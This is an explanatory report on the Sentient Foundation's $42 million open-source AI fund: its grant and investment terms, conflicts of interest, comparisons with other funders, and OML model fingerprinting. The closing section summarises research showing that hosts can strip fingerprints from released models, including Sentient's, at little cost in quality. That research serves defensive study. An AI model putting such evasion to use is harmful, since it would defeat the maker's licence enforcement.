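The Foundation has not published any terms for projects that start open and later become closed. It promises that its grants won't restrict a project's future development. Read literally, that promise would let a developer take a grant for an open library and close the next version, though the Foundation may only have meant that it won't interfere in technical decisions. For startups that receive investment, it says that openness should be one of the core principles of their growth, which is too vague to enforce. As a part owner, the Foundation could profit if a startup closed its technology and began to charge for it.

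Other funders do write openness into their terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can normally fund companies only if they are in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. It says that it may be able to make exceptions for companies elsewhere, but that these would probably need stricter commitments to open-source development, or other legal restrictions. The purpose is to comply with American charity law, which requires the fund to ensure that recipients spend the money responsibly, rather than to prevent projects from becoming closed later.

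A promise to keep everything open forever would scare off many startups and their later investors. The Foundation could ask for less. Recipients would release everything they build with its money under an open license, and a company that stops publishing would first release its last working version, including the training code if it has a model. These terms would put little burden on an honest applicant, and they would give outsiders a usable starting point if they had to continue the work without the company.

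## How the grants and investments work

Researchers, open-source software maintainers, independent developers and public-interest projects can apply for grants. Startups and teams that want to build a business on open-source AI can apply for investment.

The Foundation takes no shares in exchange for grants, claims no ownership of the work and sets no limits on the project's later development, according to *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*. A developer could therefore use a grant to build a library, later start a company around it and sell shares to other investors without asking the Foundation.

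These terms are generous compared with those of the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges program, whose grantees also own what they make but must make the results widely available to the people the work is for. The Sentient Foundation has announced no such requirement beyond the one-component rule, although a grant agreement could add conditions. The Gates program also pays only institutions, while the Sentient Foundation plans to pay individuals. This suits open-source software better, because many maintainers look after a library in their spare time and have no employer who could receive the money.

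The Foundation has not said whether a startup can get a grant for its free library, or whether a grantee can later seek investment. This matters to founders because they would give up part of their company for a $500,000 investment but no shares for a grant of the same amount.

### What an investment costs the founders

When a company issues new shares to an investor, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. The founders' smaller stake may still be worth more if the money makes the company more valuable.

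Very young companies often raise money with a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a short standard contract that the startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and gets shares later, normally when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. This lets both sides put off deciding what a company with a prototype and no customers is worth. Unlike a loan, a SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date.

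The most important number in a SAFE is usually the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money can turn into shares. If the cap is "post-money", meaning it includes the money raised through SAFEs, the investor's share is at least the investment divided by the cap. For example, a $500,000 investment at a $10 million post-money cap buys at least 5% of the company before the next round of investors.

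Suppose the founders and staff hold 9.5 million shares and the Foundation invests on those terms. Its SAFE converts into 500,000 shares, for a total of 10 million. New investors then value the company at $16 million and invest $4 million. They pay $1.60 a share and get 2.5 million shares. The last column of the table shows the same company if the Foundation had given it a $500,000 grant instead, assuming the new investors valued it the same.

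| Owner | SAFE, before the new round | SAFE, after the new round | Grant, after the new round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| Foundation | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| New investors | – | 20% | 20% |

The Foundation's 4% would be worth $800,000 at the new price, and with a grant the founders and staff would have kept it.

Founders give up a larger share under a SAFE if the company does badly. If the new investors valued the company at only $5 million before their investment, the SAFE would convert at their lower price instead of at the cap, and the Foundation would get 10% before their shares diluted it. If the company closed before the SAFE converted, the Foundation could claim its $500,000 from what remained after the company paid its creditors, which is often nothing.

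Founders can also lose track of how much they have sold, because SAFEs add up before they convert into shares. A second investor who put in $1 million at the same cap would get 10%. Post-money SAFEs don't dilute each other, so the combined 15% would come from the founders and staff.

### What "founder-friendly" usually means

The Foundation promises investments with a standard, founder-friendly structure. Its contract does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the Foundation uses a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) or what valuation cap and ownership stake are typical.

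Investors generally call a deal "founder-friendly" if it leaves the founders in control and doesn't take long to negotiate, though the term has no legal definition. An ordinary SAFE fits the description well, since it gives the investor no board seat and no vote until it converts. Tougher investors might demand the right to block a sale of the company, or to get twice their money back before the founders receive anything.

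Founders should also ask about token warrants, which entitle an investor to a portion of any tokens the company issues later. A contract with favorable share terms could still give the investor a large portion of the tokens through a warrant. The Foundation hasn't mentioned warrants, but it comes from the crypto industry, where investors often want them.

Friendlier terms give the Foundation less power to keep a company open. A standard SAFE has no clause about software licenses. If the company in the example decided to close its model, the Foundation could object, but the other shareholders could outvote its 4%. To have more power, it would need a side letter, a short agreement that the company signs along with the main contract. Some later investors might then offer less for the company because it couldn't close its technology.

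### How a nonprofit can own part of a startup

Nonprofits can make a profit, but they can't pay it out to owners. If the Foundation sold its 4% for $800,000, it could spend the money on grants, new investments or salaries. The Foundation has not said what it would do with its returns. It may not have to decide soon, because startup investors often wait seven to ten years for a payout, and many of their companies fail before then.

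The rules for the grants and investments depend on where the Sentient Foundation is registered and on its legal form. It announced its launch from Singapore and is probably registered there, but it called itself only a "nonprofit organization", which could mean several legal forms. Nonprofits in Singapore are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. Registering as a charity is a separate step that brings tax exemptions and closer supervision.

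The EU white paper for SENT should state the Foundation's legal form and registered address. ESMA's *Disclosure items for the crypto-asset white paper*, a checklist from the EU's securities regulator, requires both for whoever offers a token or asks an exchange to list it. BitGo's *MiCA crypto asset white papers*, a directory from a company that stores crypto for institutions, lists a paper by "Sentient Foundation" under the Central Bank of Ireland. The Foundation isn't necessarily Irish, because the directory also lists World Liberty Financial, an American company, under the same central bank.

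American law, for example, covers this situation in detail, though there is no sign that it applies to the Foundation. Most American foundations that get their money from one family or company are "private foundations" in tax law, and they can make program-related investments. The main aim of such an investment must be charitable, and making money can't be a significant aim. One test is whether someone who cared only about profit would have accepted the same terms. A large return doesn't disqualify the investment if the charitable purpose was real. When the foundation gets its original sum back, it has to add that amount to the minimum it must spend on charity that year.

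In 2015, for example, the Gates Foundation paid $52 million for a stake in the German vaccine developer CureVac. CureVac agreed to make the products they developed together affordable in poor countries, a promise that a commercial investor would have had little reason to ask for.

An ordinary SAFE at an ordinary price would be difficult to defend as a program-related investment, because venture funds sign such contracts every day. An enforceable promise of openness in a side letter would make the case much stronger by showing that the nonprofit had a charitable reason to invest, but it might also scare off later investors. American foundations can also buy startup shares purely to earn money, but they can't count those purchases as charitable spending.

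American law also limits who can benefit. A charity may not pass its earnings to insiders, and any gain for other private parties has to be incidental to its public purpose. Private foundations generally can't do business, even at a fair price, with their directors or large donors, or with companies in which those people together hold more than 35% of the votes.

If Sentient's founders ran an American private foundation and held that much of Sentient Labs, the foundation could not buy shares from the company. It could much more easily justify a grant to an outside developer who later put a tool on the GRID, Sentient's network, because any benefit to the founders would be indirect. But if most of its grants went to people supplying the GRID, regulators would have good reason to ask whom the program was meant to benefit.

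### The selection criteria and the council

The Foundation applies the same four criteria to grants and investments, although a good grant can look very different from a good investment. The criteria are technical capability, effect on the ecosystem, openness and long-term potential, and they do not include safety.

The Foundation could favor different kinds of applicants by weighting its published criteria differently. Suppose reviewers score two projects from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A volunteer's library gets 7 for technical capability, 9 for its effect on the ecosystem, 10 for openness and 5 for long-term potential, a total of 31. A startup with a mostly closed product gets 9, 7, 4 and 9, a total of 29. The library wins if all four criteria count equally, but the startup wins by 38 to 36 if long-term potential counts double.

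"Ecosystem" is the vaguest of the four. In the June release, the Foundation describes an open ecosystem that developers and companies worldwide can build on, which suggests that it means open-source AI in general. In Sentient's token plan, however, the "ecosystem" pool is meant for Sentient's own network. A reviewer who was thinking of the token plan could give extra points to a project for bringing users to the GRID. The Foundation could clarify which ecosystem it means in one sentence.

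The planned advisory council could give applicants some protection. The Foundation wants to fill it with veterans of the open-source AI community, who will "guide future decisions", according to The Next Web. The Foundation has not said who appoints the members, how long they serve, whether they get paid in SENT or whether they see individual applications.

A council like this will have its own conflicts of interest. People with long experience in open-source AI tend to maintain projects that could use a grant, and they know many of the other likely applicants. Barring them all would leave the council with little expertise. Funders usually require members to declare their connections and leave the room when a friend's or competitor's application comes up, which works only if someone records who left.

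### Grants and investments under one roof

Running the grants and investments together has two advantages. Startups often depend on free libraries whose maintainers earn nothing from them, and a funder that works with both groups can see which libraries matter most. Profits from a successful startup could also pay for grants after the original $42 million runs out.

A stake in a startup gives the Foundation a financial interest in other people's grant applications. For example, the Foundation might own 4% of a company that sells a tool for testing AI models when a volunteer applies for a grant to build a free version. The free tool might help thousands of developers, which is the purpose of the grant track, but it could also take most of the company's customers. The Foundation would then lose money on its stake by funding the project that better serves the public.

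Investments also have an advantage within the foundation because their success is easy to measure. The staff can report that a stake doubled in value, while a grant that kept an important library working appears in the accounts only as a cost. Over several years, this could shift money and attention toward startups even if nobody intended it.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keeps grants and investments further apart. The Mozilla Foundation gives grants, while a separate fund, Mozilla Ventures, invests in startups. The Sentient Foundation could get much of the same protection without a second organization by fixing a budget for each track in advance and having different people make the final decisions on each.

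### Recipients who build on Sentient's network

A grantee who joins the GRID could benefit the Foundation's own staff. Users need SENT to pay for the grantee's model or agent, and some who like it may buy more to stake on it. *SENT is available for trading* (2026), a notice from the crypto exchange Kraken, also lists this kind of staking as a use of the token. More demand for SENT tends to raise its price. A 1% rise would add roughly $1.1 million on paper to the team's pool of SENT, which was worth about $109 million in June.

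A single grant is unlikely to move the price by 1%, so the temptation would come from the program as a whole, if dozens of recipients ended up on the network.

Some of the grant money could go into SENT. According to Coinone, developers stake tokens to access the network and qualify for its rewards. Sentient has also set aside SENT for grants and for rewarding work on the GRID, so a project could get money from both the Foundation's program and the token pool.

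ROMA, the agent framework that the Foundation supported, already "feeds into the GRID", according to Hack VC. This isn't improper, since ROMA is open and outsiders can use it too. A grantee might also choose the GRID because it offers paying users. But it would be a problem if applicants came to believe that joining the GRID improved their chances of funding.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict, because it could use its grants to win customers for ChatGPT. It describes its fund for community groups as "product-agnostic" and lets recipients choose any tool or none. The Sentient Foundation could make the same promise, but it would give up more by doing so, because its applicants build AI products and some could become important suppliers to the GRID. Most of OpenAI's grantees are local charities, arts groups and newsrooms.

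A promise like this is hard to check from a list of winners. For example, the Foundation might make 20 awards and give 10 to projects on the GRID. That would be unsurprising if half of all applicants were on the GRID. But if only 40 of 400 were, their success rate would be 25%, against less than 3% for everyone else. GRID developers might have sent in better proposals, but the Foundation would need to explain the gap.

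Outsiders could make this comparison if the Foundation published the number of applicants and how many already had ties to Sentient. For each award, they would also need the amount, the track, any connection between the recipient and Sentient, and the names of the decision-makers. The Foundation should also publish its standard contracts so founders can read the terms before they apply.

Other funders already publish some of this information. The OpenAI Foundation reported that nearly 3,000 organizations responded to its first open call. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* lists its funding tiers, timeline and criteria on the page where applicants start.

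### How NLnet runs its grants

NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open-source technology, shows how a small funder can make its grants much easier to follow. It leads NGI Zero, a group of nonprofits that gets money from the European Commission. In October 2026, NLnet (2026) announced 47 new projects from the group's twelfth Commons Fund call, which had closed in April.

NLnet names every project and describes what the money is for. One grant is for adding physical simulation to KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards, so that designers can check how a board handles heat before paying to have it made. That description is specific enough that anyone can check in two years whether KiCad has the feature.

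All applicants, successful or not, hear the result before the public does. Each application has a number that begins with the year and month of its call, so people can tell whether a decision is due. The Sentient Foundation, which has no fixed calls, has not said how long an answer takes or whether unsuccessful applicants get one.

NLnet is also stricter about openness. It funds only free and open-source technology, which anyone can use, study, share and modify. Its reviewers don't have to decide which component is "critical", and because it gives grants, they don't have to consider the value of a stake.

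The main drawback of NLnet's procedure is that it is slow. Applicants in the April round waited about six months for the public announcement, a long time for a developer running out of savings. With rolling review, the Foundation could answer a good application within weeks. NLnet also can't prove that its choices are fair, because the public sees only the winners.

The Foundation could copy most of this without giving up rolling review. It could number applications as they arrive, promise every applicant an answer within a fixed time, and publish its new grants every three months with a paragraph about each. Startups sometimes need to keep an investment secret until they announce it themselves. The Foundation could withhold their names until then and still report how many investments it had made and how much they cost.

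## How $42 million compares with other money for open AI

In *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*, the Sentient Foundation calls its program one of the largest dedicated commitments to open-source AGI so far. The Next Web went further, writing that the money is "dedicated exclusively" to people who build AGI technologies in the open. Both claims may be true, but largely because their wording excludes most other funding for open AI.

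In 2025, NSF, the US government agency that funds basic research, committed $75 million to Ai2, the nonprofit behind OLMo, for a set of fully open models for scientists. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million, bringing the total to more than three and a half times the Foundation's. This money belongs in the comparison even though NSF's announcement doesn't mention AGI. The Foundation counts Ollama and LeRobot among the successes it wants to repeat, and training new language models is at least as close to AGI as writing software like Ollama, which runs existing ones.

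The word "exclusively" rules out Current AI, the nonprofit with more than $400 million in commitments, because it funds more than openness. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its founding partners, says Current AI also funds access to data and accountability, which includes audits and public oversight of AI. But the same standard would also rule out the Sentient Foundation, because its one-component rule could let money go to a startup with a closed model.

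Ordinary companies spend far more on open models than any charity does, but they don't count as "dedicated" because they also spend on sales staff and closed products.

The closest competitor to the Sentient Foundation's program is probably the Open Source AI Grants program of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, announced the grant program's third group of recipients, who work outside the major AI companies. One of them, ARC Prize, runs tests meant to measure progress toward AGI. The firm takes no ownership stake in return for these grants. The announcement doesn't include the grant amounts, so outsiders can't tell which of the two programs is larger.

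### Who has committed what

The table lists grants, public money and donated services first, then money that investors put into companies. The last column shows how much of each promise had been awarded or spent, according to public sources.

| Funder or company | Date | Sum | Kind of money | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Foundation | June 2026 | $42 million | Grants and investments | Open-source AGI | No awards found |
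| Current AI | Early 2025 | Over $400 million | Public and charitable funding | Data, openness and accountability in AI | Had just started spending in July 2026 |
| NSF | 2025 | $75 million over five years | Government award | Ai2's open models for science | $18.1 million obligated by June 2026 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $77 million | Technology and expertise | The same Ai2 project | Computing cluster running since May 2026 |
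| OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 | Over $125 million | Grants | Public datasets for biology and medicine | First recipients chosen |
| Open Source for Science Fund | November 2026 | $10.1 million over two years | Grants | Biology software | 18 projects chosen |
| Snorkel AI | February 2026 | $3 million | Services and credits | Open benchmarks | First recipients named in July 2026 |
| a16z | Third group in June 2025 | Undisclosed | Grants | Open AI tools, tests and experiments | Three groups of recipients named |
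| Mistral | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | Investment in the company | Open-weight and closed models | Company does not itemize its spending |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | Investment in the company | Open-weight models | Company does not itemize its spending |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | January 2026 | Over $500 million each | Sale of shares to the public | Open-weight models and paid services | Companies do not itemize their spending on open models |

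Large funding announcements usually take time to turn into awards and spending. A June 2026 copy of NSF's award record, *Research Infrastructure*, lists $18.1 million as obligated, or formally committed, to Ai2. That was nearly a quarter of NSF's share, ten months into a project that runs until July 2030. Current AI launched in early 2025, and Stanciuc reported in July 2026 that it had only just started spending. By comparison, the Sentient Foundation's five months without a published award look less unusual.

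Some of the funding is not cash either. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a summary on a website for researchers, describes Nvidia's $77 million as "technology, resources, and expertise". Nvidia makes the chips it contributes, so they may cost it much less than customers would pay. Even so, Ai2's *Open by design* (May 2026) announced that a cluster of Nvidia's machines was running for the project, and listed several models that Ai2's researchers had already produced.

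The OpenAI Foundation's grants belong in the comparison only if open data counts as open AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes projects such as OpenADMET, which will publish data on how the body absorbs drugs and hold competitions to predict it with AI models. Few people would call this funding for open-source AGI, but a developer who needs biological data to train an open model might find the data more useful than a grant.

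Investors have put much larger sums into companies that release open weights. Mistral, a French developer, and Reflection AI, an American startup, each raised more than 45 times the Foundation's $42 million in a single round. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, raised money by listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. DeepSeek rarely appears in lists of funding rounds because its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, provided its initial funding.

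These companies don't pass the money on to outside developers, and their investors expect a profit. They also decide how much of their work to release. When Reflection AI raised its $2 billion, for example, it said it would publish its models' weights but keep its training data and most of its training process private.

In its June release, the Foundation contrasts the billions of dollars going to proprietary AI with an open-source community that has long lacked a dedicated source of large-scale funding. That description fits the people who maintain free tools, but not the companies that train open-weight models, several of which can raise billions themselves.

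### What the sum could buy

With $42 million, the Foundation could make 420 grants of $100,000 or 42 investments of $1 million. If it split the money equally between the two, it could make 210 grants and 21 investments, or somewhat fewer if the program also has to pay its own staff. A $100,000 grant might pay an experienced American engineer for half a year, or an engineer in a country with lower salaries for considerably longer.

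The Open Source for Science Fund gives a better idea of what open-source projects ask for. It offered up to $250,000 over two years for tools used in one branch of biology, and up to $1 million for libraries that many branches depend on. Its ten smaller grants totaled $2.5 million, so nearly every recipient must have received the maximum. The eight larger ones averaged $950,000. With grants of those sizes, the Sentient Foundation's $42 million could support 168 specialized tools or 44 major libraries for two years.

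Even that would be small compared with the demand for funding. The science fund received 423 letters of intent from teams in 33 countries and invited some of those teams to submit full proposals. Its 18 winners were about a tenth of the full proposals, which implies a total of roughly 180. If the others asked for similar amounts, funding them all would have cost about $100 million for biology software alone. Some of the proposals were presumably weak, but the fund reported that it turned down many strong ones for lack of money.

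The Foundation could also spend the whole sum on training one model. Estimates of what this costs differ enormously, mainly because people count different things. The lowest estimates usually cover only the final training run, which produces the weights the developer will release. Such an estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran and the hourly price of renting one.

DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, from December 2024, is an estimate of this kind. The company multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours it used by an assumed price of $2 an hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and salaries aren't included either. At that price, $42 million would pay for seven such training runs.

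Larger models cost more to train. Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours for the biggest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. At $2 an hour, that comes to $62 million, so the whole Sentient program would have covered about two thirds of one run.

Before a final training run, developers train many smaller models to find out which data and settings work best. Ai2 estimated from its own research that this exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. The final run would then be the remaining 18%, so dividing its cost by 0.18 gives the cost of the whole effort. The table applies this 18% share to both DeepSeek's and Meta's models, though neither company has published its own figure.

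| Model | Final run at $2 per chip-hour | Whole effort, if 82% is exploratory | What $42 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | $31 million | All of it, with $11 million left over |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | $62 million | $343 million | About 12% |

Ai2 has a reason to favor a high figure, because it argues that labs waste money repeating experiments that others have kept secret. But the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

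Both models in the table are about two years old or older, and a developer could now match them for much less. Leading companies rarely publish what their newest models cost. The Foundation could probably pay for a respectable mid-sized model from start to finish, but it would have little left to fund anyone else. NSF and Nvidia already provide Ai2 with about $30 million a year in money and equipment for this kind of work.

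A cheaper option would be to pay developers to publish their experiments. Suppose a team plans a $31 million training effort, of which about $25 million is exploratory. If another team's published records let it skip a fifth of the exploratory work, it would save about $5 million. A $200,000 grant to prepare those records for publication would be well spent even if only one team used them. The Foundation's one-component rule does not require developers to publish such records, but its reviewers could reward doing so under the openness criterion.

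### Half an hour of capital spending

In October 2026, Fortune reported that year's capital spending plans for the four technology companies spending the most. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of about $740 billion is roughly $84 million an hour. The Sentient Foundation's $42 million would cover about half an hour of that spending. If the Foundation spreads its money over five years, each year's $8.4 million would cover about six minutes.

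However, the comparison exaggerates the gap between open and closed AI. Capital spending pays for buildings, power equipment and chips, and the companies use many of those chips to serve customers rather than to train models. Amazon's total also includes warehouses for its retail business. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have all released open-weight models, and many developers of open models rent computers in these companies' data centers.

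Still, the Foundation can't compete with these companies at building data centers or training the largest models, since even ten times as much money would cover their spending for only five hours.

### Where a small grant can matter

Money goes much further in software, because a developer has to write an improvement only once and anyone can copy it for free. One example is NumPy, a free library for fast arithmetic on large tables of numbers in Python, the main programming language of AI research. Its developers released version 1.0 in 2006, and for more than a decade they had no grant for the project. Many worked on it in their spare time or alongside university jobs.

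NumPy received its first grant in 2017, when the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $645,000 over two years to pay for developers at the University of California, Berkeley. By then, much of the world's scientific software depended on the library. The Sentient Foundation's $42 million could fund 65 grants of that size.

NumPy became indispensable without any grants, so its early growth didn't depend on them. But an old, popular library needs a lot of dull work, such as fixing obscure bugs and checking other people's changes, and volunteers tend to work on what interests them. A grant can pay someone to do this work full time.

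SGLang, a more recent case, received an a16z grant in 2025. It runs language models on servers so that many users can share the same chips. According to Radovanovic and Bornstein, it was handling trillions of tokens a day at the time. These tokens are words or pieces of words, unrelated to SENT.

At that scale, even a small improvement is valuable. Suppose SGLang handles two trillion tokens a day and the computing costs 10 cents per million tokens, or $200,000 a day. A change that cut that cost by 1% would save users $2,000 a day. If a $100,000 grant paid for the change, the savings would exceed the grant after 50 days.

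Most of the savings would go to companies, which could pay for the work themselves. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it, since everyone gets the improvement for free. But investors may fund a tool once it is popular enough. vLLM, a program that does much the same job as SGLang, received an a16z grant in 2023. In January 2026, some of its developers launched a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors including a16z. Another $100,000 would make little difference to a project with that much backing.

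Large AI companies also support some open tools directly. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba had each donated a project to the foundation, which maintains open software for AI agents and now has ten projects. OpenAI's is a common format for requests to AI models. These donations were software rather than money, and the companies presumably chose projects they wanted other developers to adopt.

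A small grant therefore matters most for software that many people need but that is hard to turn into a business. Zarr Python, one of the first projects supported by the Open Source for Science Fund, is a library that stores enormous tables of numbers in pieces, so a program can load only the part it needs. Biologists use it for microscope images too large for a computer's memory. Its developers will use their grant to speed it up with Rust, a faster programming language, so that data loads faster when training AI models.

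## Sentient's own technology: fingerprinted models and agent software

Grants run out, so a developer who wants to keep working on an open model also needs an income. Sentient proposes OML, a way to publish a model and still charge for its use. In *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*, the Foundation also names four projects related to AI agents: ROMA, Open Deep Search, EvoSkills and Arena.

### The problem OML is meant to solve

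A company that puts a model's weights online can't see who is running the model or count its answers, because the answers don't pass through the company's servers. The license might require payment, but the company would first have to find out who was using the model, and a website that sells answers can lie about which model produces them.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, proposed a type of model that would avoid this problem. Sentient's three best-known founders, Viswanath, Tyagi and Nailwal, are among the authors. The letters stand for open, monetizable and loyal, which Cheng and colleagues defined as follows in their original white paper:

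- **Open:** Anyone can get the model and run it on their own machine, and the owner can't change that copy afterward. Users give up some transparency in return.
- **Monetizable:** The model works well only on inputs that the owner has authorized, and the owner authorizes them only after payment.
- **Loyal:** The model works only with the owner's approval, so the owner can refuse uses that seem unsafe or unethical.

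A loyal model would also be monetizable, because the owner could withhold approval until the user paid.

"Open" has an unusual meaning in OML. In a later version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues compare an OML model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. Most commercial software fits that description. A model whose owner must approve every use would also fail the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

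### The ideal version and why it is hard to build

In the ideal version, a user first computes a code from their question and sends that code to the model's owner. If the user has paid and the owner approves, the owner returns a permission token that is valid only for that question. The user then runs the model on their own computer, giving it both the question and the token.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into three numerical requirements. Let *d* be the distance between the OML model's answer and the original model's answer to the same question. With a valid token, *d* must be no larger than a small number, ε-utility, so that paying customers get nearly the original quality. With a missing or forged token, *d* must be larger than a second number, ε-robust, which is larger than ε-utility. A third number, ε-overhead, limits the extra computing. If it is 0.1, for example, the OML model may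 take at most 10% longer than the original.

The user has the weights, so if the token check is a separate step in the program, the user can delete it and keep the rest. The owner therefore has to mix the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would ruin the model.

Even then, a user can collect authorized answers and train a substitute model on them. Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML design is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers. They also show, under some simplifying assumptions, that the number of answers sufficient for a good substitute is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error the user will tolerate, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. To stay safe, the owner must stop serving a customer before the customer reaches that number, even though the owner earns money on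 every answer.

The paper covers several ways to build the ideal version. The owner could scramble the program to hide the check, but a skilled attacker may still find it. The owner could run the check inside a sealed part of a computer chip, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Encrypting the whole calculation would give the strongest guarantee, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that it would often make the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

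OML 1.0, the version that Sentient's researchers built, is much less ambitious. It is supposed to catch people after they use the model without permission and make them pay, but it doesn't stop them from using it. The researchers call this "next-day security".

### How fingerprinting works

OML 1.0 relies on fingerprints, which are secret question-and-answer pairs that the maker trains into the model. A good fingerprint question looks ordinary, but its answer is one that other models would almost never give. For example, the question might be "What should I plant along a shady wall?" and the answer "rhubarb".

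The maker chooses many such pairs and trains the model on them. Training on odd answers can damage the model's other knowledge, so the maker mixes in ordinary material and penalizes changes that make the model worse at its normal work. The maker also trains the model to give the secret answers when other instructions surround the question, because a company that runs a chatbot usually adds its own instructions to what the customer types.

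The maker then releases the model to companies that want to offer it to the public. Each host signs a license, puts down a deposit and promises to request permission for every question it answers, although it can send the requests in batches. In Cheng and colleagues' design, each host also gets a copy with its own fingerprints, so a match can reveal whose copy is in use.

To check on a host, an inspector poses as an ordinary customer and asks some of the secret questions. If enough of the secret answers come back and the host has no record of requesting permission, the host loses some or all of its deposit.

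A host might cheat by leaving only a small fraction of its questions unreported. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a host who hides a fraction α of its questions escapes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. If it hides a tenth of them, it has a 90% chance of passing one check but only about a 1% chance of passing 44. This formula assumes that the fingerprint always works.

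### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model might answer "rhubarb" by chance, so one match proves little. Suppose an unrelated model has a 0.1% chance of matching each fingerprint. If the maker tries 20 fingerprints on each model and treats a single match as proof, it will falsely accuse about 2% of the unrelated models it tests.

Requiring three matches reduces this to about one in a million. There are 1,140 ways to choose three fingerprints out of 20, and the chance of matching any particular three is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Multiplying the two gives 1.14 in a million, very close to the exact figure.

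The test also has to catch real copies, even if further training has erased some of their fingerprints. The test misses a copy only when two or fewer fingerprints survive. If each fingerprint survives with probability 0.5, this happens in only 211 of the 1,048,576 equally likely combinations of surviving and erased fingerprints, so the maker catches the copy 99.98% of the time. The table shows how this rate changes if fewer fingerprints survive.

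| Chance that each fingerprint survives | Chance of at least 3 matches in 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% |
| 35% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 6% | 11.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

A model's maker can therefore still detect nearly every copy after most of the fingerprints are lost, but the test becomes unreliable once about 90% are gone.

All these figures assume that the fingerprints are independent, so losing one doesn't make losing another more likely. If they tend to survive or disappear together, a 50% survival rate could mean that half of all copies keep all 20 fingerprints and the other half keep none, and the maker would catch only half of the copies. False accusations can also become more common, because two models trained on similar text may share several odd answers. The maker can reduce this risk by testing the fingerprints on many unrelated models before release.

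Independence is least plausible when someone removes the fingerprints on purpose, because a method that removes one will probably remove most of the others.

### How many fingerprints a model can hold

Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 fingerprints into a model with seven billion weights, and its accuracy on standard language tests stayed close to normal. They also trained fingerprinted models further on ordinary material, as a host might do to adapt a model to its business. At least half of the fingerprints generally survived in models that had started with no more than 2,000.

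By 2025, some of the same researchers had put 24,576 fingerprints into a version of Llama with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse. They chose answers that were unusual but still sensible, so the model had less to unlearn.

The maker needs many fingerprints because each may work only once. When the maker uses a match to prove a violation, it may have to reveal the question and answer, and every other host can then block that question. At 20 fingerprints per test, 1,000 fingerprints last for 50 tests and 24,576 last for more than 1,200.

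Giving each host its own fingerprints creates another risk, because hosts who work together can compare their copies. It also requires the maker to hand out copies individually. If the maker posts a single file for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, every copy has the same fingerprints, and a match identifies the model but not who leaked or misused it.

Sentient has fingerprinted Dobby, a chatbot model it made by training Llama further. More than 650,000 people took part in the fingerprinting campaign, and Sentient promised them part ownership of the model, recorded in unique blockchain tokens called NFTs. If they all owned equal shares and Dobby earned $1 million a year, each person would get about $1.50 a year.

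Sentient's press release about the campaign described Dobby as loyal because it follows its community's principles, whereas loyalty in the OML paper means that the owner can refuse a use. The release also called the fingerprinting mechanism "tamper-resistant", but Sentient's own researchers have since given good reason to doubt that.

### Most fingerprints fail against a determined host

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting schemes against a host who wants to evade them. The host has the weights and knows how the scheme works but doesn't know the secret pairs. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether fingerprints survived ordinary changes, such as further training or new instructions, made by people who weren't trying to remove them.

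The host also can't use another model of the same quality to reword the answers. This restriction is reasonable because a host with such a model wouldn't need to steal one.

Eight of the ten schemes failed completely, with none of their fingerprints producing a match. One of the eight was Sentient's own method. Evading it reduced the model's performance by less than 5%, as measured by four standard tests covering instruction following, school math, graduate-level science and general knowledge. A host might well accept that loss to avoid a large license fee.

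Nasery and colleagues write in their abstract that they bypassed all ten schemes completely, but in their detailed results, some fingerprints survived in two of the schemes. The failure rate was 94% for the scheme that plants invented facts about made-up novels and 65% for the one that uses a watermark.

The difference between 94% and 65% has a large effect on detection. If each fingerprint survived independently, a maker who tried 20 of them and required three matches would catch only 11.5% of copies under the invented-facts scheme, but 98.8% under the watermark. The watermark needs a stricter threshold because an unrelated model has about a 1% chance of matching each fingerprint. Requiring five matches would bring the risk of a false accusation back to about one in a million, and the maker would still catch about 88% of copies.

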